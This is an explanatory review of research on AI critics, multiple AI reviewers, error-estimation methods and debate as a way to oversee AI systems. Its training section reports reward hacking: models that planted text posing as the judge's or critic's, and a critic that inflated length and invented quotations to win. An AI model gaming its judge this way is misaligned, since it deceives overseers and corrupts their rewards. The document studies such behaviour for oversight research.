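There is little controlled evidence on newer critics. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a test of AI code reviewers, still relies on the experiment with 29 developers for its warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

Recent studies of other kinds of AI help also found that people benefit mostly when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which confidence was low. AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported two experiments and found no overall advantage for simple forms of help. In one experiment, people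 who researched an answer online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. A person with such knowledge shouldn't simply defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), on cases where the AI was unsure, raters who checked facts without help were right 69.3% of the time and the AI was right 60% of the time, so deferring to it every time would have lowered the raters' accuracy on those cases by about 9 percentage points.

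Developers may still like reviews that steer their attention. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found in a field trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar that developers generally preferred AI-led reviews, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A reviewer who reads the output before the critique will probably be steered less, but will need more time.

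### When the author model decides

Many automated systems have no human at this point, so the model that wrote the output also decides which objections to accept. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on data cleaning in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*. One model proposed steps to clean up a table, such as putting dates into one format, and a second model criticised the steps for up to three rounds. The researchers call this debate, although nobody judged between the two models and the first model revised its own work.

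An aggressive critic raised 23.5 objections per task to original plans of only about ten steps, and the author accepted 95.3% of the objections. The revised plans had about 13 steps, and only 48.1% of the steps added in response to the critic dealt with a real problem in the data.

With a critic, the average score fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks, where the original plan was at least 95% right, and rose by 3.2 points on hard tasks, where it was less than 60% right. Some of this difference would appear even with a useless critic, because a nearly perfect plan has almost no room to improve and a poor one has less room to get worse. The score also measures only the share of steps that refer to columns that exist. In a related test, the critic made almost no difference to how many cells in the cleaned table were correct.

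The critic did much better when the task was to find errors in a table than when it was to plan how to clean one. The share of reported errors that were real rose from 28% to 69%, and the share of real errors found rose from 17% to 44%. Parmar and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the objections are to verify. A critic can look up a single cell to see whether it is wrong, but has no similar way to check whether a whole plan is sensible.

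### A rule for accepting objections

These results suggest a rule for when to accept objections without checking them. Let q be the share of objections that are true, g the average gain from accepting a true one, and l the average loss from accepting a false one. Accepting 100 objections gains 100qg and loses 100(1 − q)l, so unchecked acceptance pays only if

qg > (1 − q)l

If a false objection does as much harm as a true one does good, more than half of the objections have to be true.

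The first reviewer in the batch of 1,000 outputs raised 20 correct objections and 95 false ones, so q, the share of objections that were correct, was 17%. Accepting them all is worthwhile only if the gain from a correct objection is more than 4.75 times the loss from a false one. Suppose each correct objection leads to a repair and each false one ruins a sound output. The batch starts with 50 faulty outputs and ends with 50 − 20 + 95 = 125, so the failure rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. If only one false objection in ten ruined an output, the batch would end with about 40 faulty outputs, a small improvement.

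The gain and loss also depend on what is at stake. For a clinic, accepting a false objection might add an unnecessary sentence to a message, while accepting a true one might correct a dangerous dose. A q of 17% could then be good enough, but not if false objections led the AI to delete warnings that patients needed.

A true objection helps little if the author can't fix the fault. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model reviewed its own answers to maths problems, and 41 of its 59 objections were true, so q was 69%. Only 9 of those 41 led to a correct answer, so g was about 0.22 of an answer. The model acted on only 3 of the 18 false objections, but all three turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which suggests that l was about 1. The expected gain per objection, 0.15, is therefore smaller than the expected loss, 0.31, so under the rule objections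 should not be accepted unchecked. The model avoided most of the damage only because it ignored the other 15 false objections. Had it acted on all 18 with the same result, accuracy would have fallen from 52% without review to 43%.

Parmar and colleagues derive a similar condition. Let a be the share of items that are already right, c the share that the critic judges correctly, and r the chance that the author repairs a fault once the critic has found it. The critic helps if

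(1 − a) × c × r > a × (1 − c)

The left side is the share of items the critic rescues, and the right side is the share it damages. If 80% of items are initially right and the author can repair every fault, the critic has to judge more than 80% of items correctly. If the author can repair only one fault in five, the critic has to judge more than 95% correctly. Parmar and colleagues report that their condition predicts the critic's effect in all nine of their tasks, but they rated the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low", so this is weaker support than it sounds.

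### Remedies compared

An organisation can raise q by making the critic run a check before it objects, or by telling the author to accept only objections that cite evidence. Parmar and colleagues tried both with Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Arrangement | Average score | Change from no critic |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 81.4% | – |
| Author checks its own plan by running code | 80.1% | −1.3 points (not significant) |
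| Critic only reads | 74.3% | −7.0 points |
| Critic runs code on the table | 81.7% | +0.3 points |
| Critic runs code, author accepts only objections with evidence | 86.7% | +5.3 points |

Letting the critic run code removed the average loss, but the score rose clearly only when the author also demanded evidence for objections. In a separate test with a critic that only read, demanding evidence cut the share of objections the author accepted from 95.3% to 60.3%. The best arrangement without code gained 2.7 points, which could be chance. Giving the author the same tools to check its own work didn't help, so the separate critic seems to matter too. These tests used small tables, and the scores measure only whether the steps refer to real columns.

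Trębacz and colleagues also found that a code reviewer caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and see the whole project. But the check has to suit the task. One of Parmar's critics used a checklist to test whether each value already appeared in the table. When the task was to fill in missing values, this critic wrongly rejected 66.3% of the valid ones. An evidence rule can also filter out true objections. Quoting a wrong figure is easier than proving that a message lacks a necessary warning, so the author may dismiss the objection about the warning.

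When a critic has no way to check an output, an expert has to decide whether it is correct. *ProofCouncil* (2026), for example, used an AI critic on open mathematical problems. The critic blocked many wrong proofs, but it accepted one that rested on an unproved claim and repeatedly rejected another that human referees found correct apart from minor revisions.

Human checking takes time, so Trębacz and colleagues include its cost in their own version of the rule:

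expected benefit = q × saving from a true objection − cost of checking − (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

If a person needs five minutes to check each of the 115 objections in the example, confirming the 20 real faults takes just over nine and a half hours, or about 29 minutes per fault. If 56.5% of the objections were true, as in Shen, it would take about 9 minutes per fault. The person will also make mistakes. If they accept 90% of the true objections and 10% of the false ones, and each accepted objection has the full effect described above, they repair 18 outputs and make 9.5 good ones faulty. The batch then ends with 41.5 faulty outputs, far fewer than the 125 left by accepting every objection unchecked, but not many fewer than the original 50.

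Another option is to use the critic only where first drafts are weak, because a larger share of its objections will then be true. Half of the example reviewer's objections are true when 20% of the outputs are faulty. If accepting a true objection helps as much as accepting a false one hurts, accepting all of them does more good than harm only when more than 20% of the outputs are faulty.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 116 programming problems. The reviewing model couldn't run the code, and the program it returned became the final answer, so nobody checked its changes.

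| Author | Correct drafts | Reviewer | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Claude was the better programmer here, so the gain when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts could come from a stronger reviewer rather than weaker drafts. But with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer in both cases, there was a net gain of 15 correct programs when it reviewed its own drafts and a net loss of 10 when it reviewed Claude's. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts but only 3 of Claude's 10, so the few errors in Claude's drafts were probably also harder to fix.

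Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a draft needs any change before it rewrites anything, though they didn't test this. An organisation can also measure the failure rate for each kind of task and use the critic only for the kinds that fail more often. A clinic whose AI makes errors in 3% of appointment reminders and 25% of replies about medication would use the critic only for the medication replies.

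## Adding more reviewers and estimating what they all missed

Another reviewer helps only by catching errors that the others miss. If reviewers miss errors independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, their combined detection rate is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the reviewers' own detection rates. Two independent reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%, three would catch 78% and five would catch 92%. With 50 faulty outputs, one reviewer would miss 30 and five would miss only 4.

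Real groups of reviewers do worse than this because they share blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting part of it. He ran the papers through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and through two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. If the eleven scores in Litvak's results had come from independent reviewers, the group would have missed about one error in 6,500 instead of 7 in 100.

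The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had run many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but none of the systems flagged this possibility.

Litvak did not measure false objections. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Some must repeat each other or describe real flaws that the papers already had, but somebody would have to sort them. An AI model did the scoring and Litvak only spot-checked it, so a difference of a few errors between two systems means little.

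### Which errors reviewers miss together

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors were misreported citations, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general faults such as an abstract that contradicts the main text. Each kind came in three strengths. For example, a subtle citation error slightly changed a quoted value, and a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

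The table leaves out the reviewers that caught almost nothing and averages the rest. The last column gives the highest rate any of the twelve systems reached.

| Papers and kind of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant | Best system, all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 46.7% |
| Astrophysics: numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 91.1% |
| Astrophysics: mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 75.6% |
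| Astrophysics: general | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 82.2% |
| Machine learning: citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% | 60.0% |
| Machine learning: numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| Machine learning: mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Machine learning: general | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Severity is a poor guide to how hard an error is to find. Reviewers caught subtle general errors, such as typos, more often than clear ones, such as a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results. In astrophysics, they missed about three-quarters of the blatant citation errors.

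To check a citation, a reviewer often has to read the cited paper. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, had the best citation score. It always retrieves the cited papers. No other system caught more than 26.7% of the citation errors in that field. One of the others, the coding agent Claude Code, could download papers but never did, according to its logs. In machine learning, the models seemed to have learned enough of the literature to check citations without retrieving the papers, and Skepthical had no advantage.

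Zubeldia and colleagues also measured how far pairs of reviewers caught the same errors in the astrophysics papers. They used the correlation r, which is 0 if two reviewers' catches coincide no more than chance would predict and 1 if both catch exactly the same errors. The values ran from 0.2 to 0.54. For any two reviewers, the correlation determines how many errors both of them miss:

share missed by both = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + r × √[d₁(1 − d₁) × d₂(1 − d₂)]

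For two reviewers who each catch 40% of the 50 faulty outputs, it gives these results:

| Correlation between the two reviewers | Combined detection rate | Faulty outputs both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 20 |
| 0.54 | 51% | 24 |
| 1 (identical) | 40% | 30 |

Over the range that Zubeldia and colleagues measured, a second reviewer therefore adds 11 to 19 percentage points, rather than the 24 it would add if the reviewers were independent.

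Two good reviewers that work differently can be nearly independent on some kinds of error. When Claude Code had detailed instructions, its correlation with Skepthical on citation errors was only about 0.04. Skepthical caught 47% of these errors and Claude Code caught 27%, and the formula implies that together they caught about 60%.

### Different models and different people

Pooling different models produces a similar shortfall. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, ran six models in the same reviewing program on 24 papers from eight fields. The best model caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and all six together caught 83.3%. Six reviewers with the same individual scores would have caught 99.3% if their misses had been independent. Some of the gap may come from the planted errors themselves, since the researchers checked 40 of them by hand and judged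 only 33 to be clearly errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared three AI reviewing systems with the human reviewers of 70 machine-learning papers. In an average paper, about 7 paragraphs received comments from both groups, 9 from only the humans, and 15 from only the AI systems. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems concentrated more on experiments, mathematics and particular claims. Counting paragraphs can't show which comments were right, or whether two comments on the same paragraph made the same point.

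*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The table compares three AI reviewers with the human reviewers that the scientists rated highest and lowest on each paper.

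| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. The result on correctness is firmer than the one on significance, because two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on how significant it was only 60% of the time. The AI reviewers were also limited to five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit, so the humans' averages may include more minor points.

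About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched no human criticism, and 82% of these were correct. This is a good reason to add an AI reviewer to a human panel, but adding three brings less than three times the benefit. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that humans had made. Three would have raised about 61% if they were independent, but they actually raised 46%. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two humans.

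Kim and colleagues also used the scientists' comments to identify 16 weaknesses particular to the AI reviewers. The most common was not knowing what a field considers normal. One AI reviewer faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing details that the CERN laboratory ordinarily keeps internal. Others made excessive demands. AI reviewers can overlook real omissions, but they can also report information as missing when the paper contains it. One claimed that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its data, although the paper devoted eight lines and an equation to the correction.

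In other comparisons, too, people differed from one another more than models did. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI models tended to name the same limitations of a research paper as each other, while experts differed in which ones they named. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by AI, about which research records belonged in a literature review. Seven of the 316 relevant records appeared in only one set, always one made by people.

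Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee variety either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them. These results come from models answering questions, not reviewing papers, and Skepthical and Claude Code show that strong reviewers can still find different errors. An organisation should therefore measure the overlap between its own reviewers.

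### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Litvak knew that seven errors had escaped every system because he had planted them himself. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there are, but we can estimate the total from the overlap between the errors two reviewers find. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a new catch is marked. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using it in 1992 to estimate the number of undiscovered faults.

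Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a long report. Reviewer B, working separately, finds 10, and 6 of these are also on A's list. B found 6 of A's 12 errors, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If B's 10 are half of the total, the report contains about 20:

estimated total = A's errors × B's errors ÷ errors both found = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

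| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A missed | 4 | 4 (estimated) | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the formula from a table like this one. B caught half of the errors A found (6 of 12), so if the reviewers are independent, B should also have caught half of the errors A missed (4 of 8).

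With numbers this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. The estimated number of errors remaining would be 7 if the two lists had shared 5 errors instead of 6, and about 2 if they had shared 7. El-Emam and Laitenberger prefer a version by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives a total of 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1 = 19.4 errors. It also works if the reviewers share no errors, a case in which the simpler formula would divide by zero.

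Before using either version, someone has to remove the false objections and decide which entries on the two lists describe the same error. If B's list also contained 5 false objections, the estimated total would rise to 12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30. The reviewers must also look for the same kinds of error. If A checks only figures and B checks only citations, they will share few errors however thorough they are, and the estimate will be far too high.

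Shared blind spots have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. Suppose the report also lacks ten necessary passages, and neither reviewer notices. Their lists are the same as before, with 12 errors from A, 10 from B, and 6 in common, so the estimate stays at 20. But the report now has 30 faults, and 14 remain unfound instead of 4.

The estimate is too low even when both reviewers have some chance of finding each error. In the earlier batch, 25 errors were easy, with a 70% chance of detection, and 25 were hard, with a 10% chance. Two reviewers would each find 20 errors on average and share about 12.5, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 12.5 = 32, but the true number is 50. Together the reviewers would have found 27.5 different errors, so they would expect 4.5 more when 22.5 remain. This happens with a correlation of only about 0.38 between the reviewers,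 well within the range that Zubeldia and colleagues measured among AI reviewers.

Tests on real documents show the same bias. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used inspections by NASA professionals of software requirements with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and proposed using past experience to correct them. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, however, which used defects that arose naturally, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

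A rough estimate can still help someone decide whether to review a document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects and found that Chapman's version led to better decisions than never reinspecting. If reviewers who probably share blind spots get an estimate of 15 remaining errors, another review is almost certainly worthwhile, because the true number is probably higher. An estimate of one or two is much weaker evidence that the document is clean. A team can test whether reviewers notice omissions by deleting ten necessary passages from a copy before the review. If the reviewers notice none of the deletions, the estimate doesn't cover omissions.

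### Choosing the next reviewer

The cheapest option is to run the same AI reviewer again. Litvak ran each of the general-purpose models three more times and found no additional errors, though he did not try settings that make a model's answers vary more. These repeat runs are an extreme case of reviewers missing the same errors, which suggests that the money is better spent elsewhere.

Adding a different model usually turns up new errors, but fewer each time. The general-purpose models in Litvak's test together caught 91 errors, and the two commercial tools raised that to 93. One of these tools, Refine.ink, caught 57 errors in ten papers for about $500, or $8.77 per error. But a team already using all the general-purpose models would find at most two new errors for that $500, at a cost of at least $250 each. A team using only the best single model would gain much more, because Refine.ink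 caught more of the errors that model missed than any other system did.

A different kind of reviewer is more likely than another similar one to catch what the current reviewers all miss. If every reviewer judges citations from memory, one that must open the cited papers is a better addition than another strong model that can't see them. If the reviewers are all AI, a person who knows the field can tell whether an objection ignores the field's normal practice. Adding people does not always help, though. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a software inspection experiment in which teams of two and four inspectors did about equally well, and both did better than one inspector.

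The most direct remedy for omissions is a checklist of what every output of a given kind must contain. A clinic's checklist for replies about medication might include the dose, the main side effects and when to seek urgent help. The reviewer has to quote the passage that supplies each item, and an item without a passage is a possible omission. This helps because AI reviewers are much better at finding something present than at noticing something absent. The reviewer needs every relevant file, and somebody has to confirm that an item is missing, because AI reviewers often overlook passages that are there. The checklist also can't catch the omission of anything not on it.

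There is indirect evidence that this would work. Zubeldia and colleagues gave models a short prompt that named and briefly described the four kinds of error. Compared with a one-sentence request for a review, this prompt raised detection by 8 to 16 percentage points in astrophysics and by 12 to 38 in machine learning. In astrophysics, it also raised the share of false objections on papers without planted errors from 1–9% to 17–27%. With a much longer prompt that gave detailed instructions on how to check, that share was only 3–6%. None of these prompts specifically covered missing content, so an organisation would need to test its checklist on outputs with planted omissions.

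The clinic can compare these options on the errors that its present reviewers miss. In its seeded test, the doctors missed 18 of 30 planted errors. Suppose the clinic tries each option on the drafts containing those 18 errors, and a different AI model finds 5 while a checklist finds 9. The clinic should add the checklist first, if its false objections don't take too long to sort. It should then test the model again on the remaining 9 errors, because the checklist may have caught the same 5 that the model found.

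## Having two models argue before a judge

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge decides which answer is right. With only a critic, nobody has to argue the other side, so whoever judges the output must work out without help which objections are true.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They argued that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A debater defending a false claim has to keep its whole story consistent, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw and show it to the judge.

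Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used debates about little-known science and technology. In one, about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The copy of Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the copy assigned the false one argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

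Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, because judges may favour whoever speaks second. The researchers also made a copy of every debate with the order of the arguments swapped. Human judges chose a statement before and after reading a debate, and were not allowed to look anything up.

### Consultancy

To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. The judge can usually question the model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that people often use AI in much the same way, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

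Consultancy measures how easily unchallenged advice misleads a judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the early experiments, Julian Michael said one judge believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. If researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, such a judge is right only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time.

Real advisers are usually right more often than that. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 82% of the time. A debate that beats consultancy with assigned answers may therefore not beat ordinary advice. Some newer experiments use open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer.

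### The early experiments

Results before 2025 depended largely on what the judge could see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Some of that gain may have come from the debaters quoting useful passages rather than from their arguing against each other. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the same information as the debaters, the judge did not consistently answer better with a debate than alone.

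### People as judges

The study by Carro and colleagues included 507 people across five experiments. The table gives their accuracy before they read anything and at the end. In a weighted vote, more confident judges count for more.

| Arrangement | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
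| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The main result for debate comes from the 92 people in the second row. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. If the debates had no tendency to move people towards the truth, a split this lopsided would be rare (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). The 95% confidence interval for the size of the gain, calculated from the number of switches, runs from about 7 to 26 percentage points.

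It also doesn't show that debate is better than consultancy. One group can show a significant gain and the other none even when the two methods have equal effects. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, a gap small enough for chance to explain (a simple test gives p ≈ 0.24). The changes in accuracy, a rise of 16 points with debate and a fall of 2.5 with consultancy, are stronger evidence for debate (p ≈ 0.03 before any correction). Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

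Carro and colleagues also balanced the judges' prior beliefs, which let them see whether debate corrected mistaken people or misled those who began with the right belief. Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers with right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 judges who began with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 who began with the right one. Random switching could explain a rise in the first group, which started well below 50%, but it would have lowered accuracy in the second. Neither rise is statistically significant on its own, and the first group's final accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

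Because of this balancing, the average gain applies to an artificial mix of people. If nine in ten judges began with the right general belief, the same rates would produce a gain of about 10 points instead of 16. The consultancy experiment was less balanced, with 48 people beginning with the right belief and 32 with the wrong one, which helps explain why that group started out more accurate.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. This is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

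### Panels and votes

Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy, but the groups never voted together. The researchers formed all 72 afterwards from people who had read the same debate. The weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45, so there is little reason to prefer either.

Most of the benefit of voting is what arithmetic predicts. If each of three independent judges is right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right

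0.576³ + 3 × 0.576² × 0.424 = 61%

of the time. The same arithmetic works against judges who are usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 44.4% of the time produce a majority that is right only 42% of the time. In the study, majority votes were right in 83.3% of the groups where most members began with the right general belief, but in only 41.7% of the others.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. In the discussion groups, accuracy was 63.0% right after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, although confidence kept rising.

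The judges' confidence before any discussion was more useful. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. An organisation could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone who can check the facts, which might be cheaper than assigning three judges to every case. But at a threshold of 85, only 27.6% of verdicts remained, so most cases would need that second check.

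### AI models as judges

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 declined from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance (p = 0.068). Claude also declined under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left little room for a debate to improve their accuracy.

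Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed some AI judges to start from a wrong general belief. Averaged over judges with right and wrong starting beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following its instructions. The paper's title suggests that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments, which is too strong a claim for such varied results.

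In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) try to explain when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, one model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution without a critic.

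They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Their score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
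|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The debating model was better than the judge at solving problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

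Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions were always both present or both absent, so we can't tell which matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for incorrect solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. In a batch with 50 faulty outputs, the judge would reject four or five more of them.

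### Training models through debate

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts on debates as the reward in training. The aim is to discourage reward hacking, in which a model learns to fool its judge instead of solving the task.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic.

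The researchers then trained the same model to play both the solver and a critic that earned more reward the less the judge believed the solver. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters more, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy begins to drop and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

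The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers imposed length limits of up to 150 words. Even then it quibbled over the wording of problems, and when the researchers weakened the judge it invented quotations. Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded for winning.

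In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and after training they keep only the solver's first answer. That reasoning doesn't apply when staff at a clinic or law firm use the critic's objections to decide whether to accept an output, because they need those objections to be true.

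### Objections to debate

A debater can win by being persuasive even when it is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on expert-level questions where two stronger models gave different answers and one of them was right. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the models instead looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their minds, the judges were right 62.1% of the time.

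Cooperation is a good option when both models are trying to be right. Much of the gain can come from the stronger models agreeing on an answer, which the judge then approves. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten both cooperation and debate.

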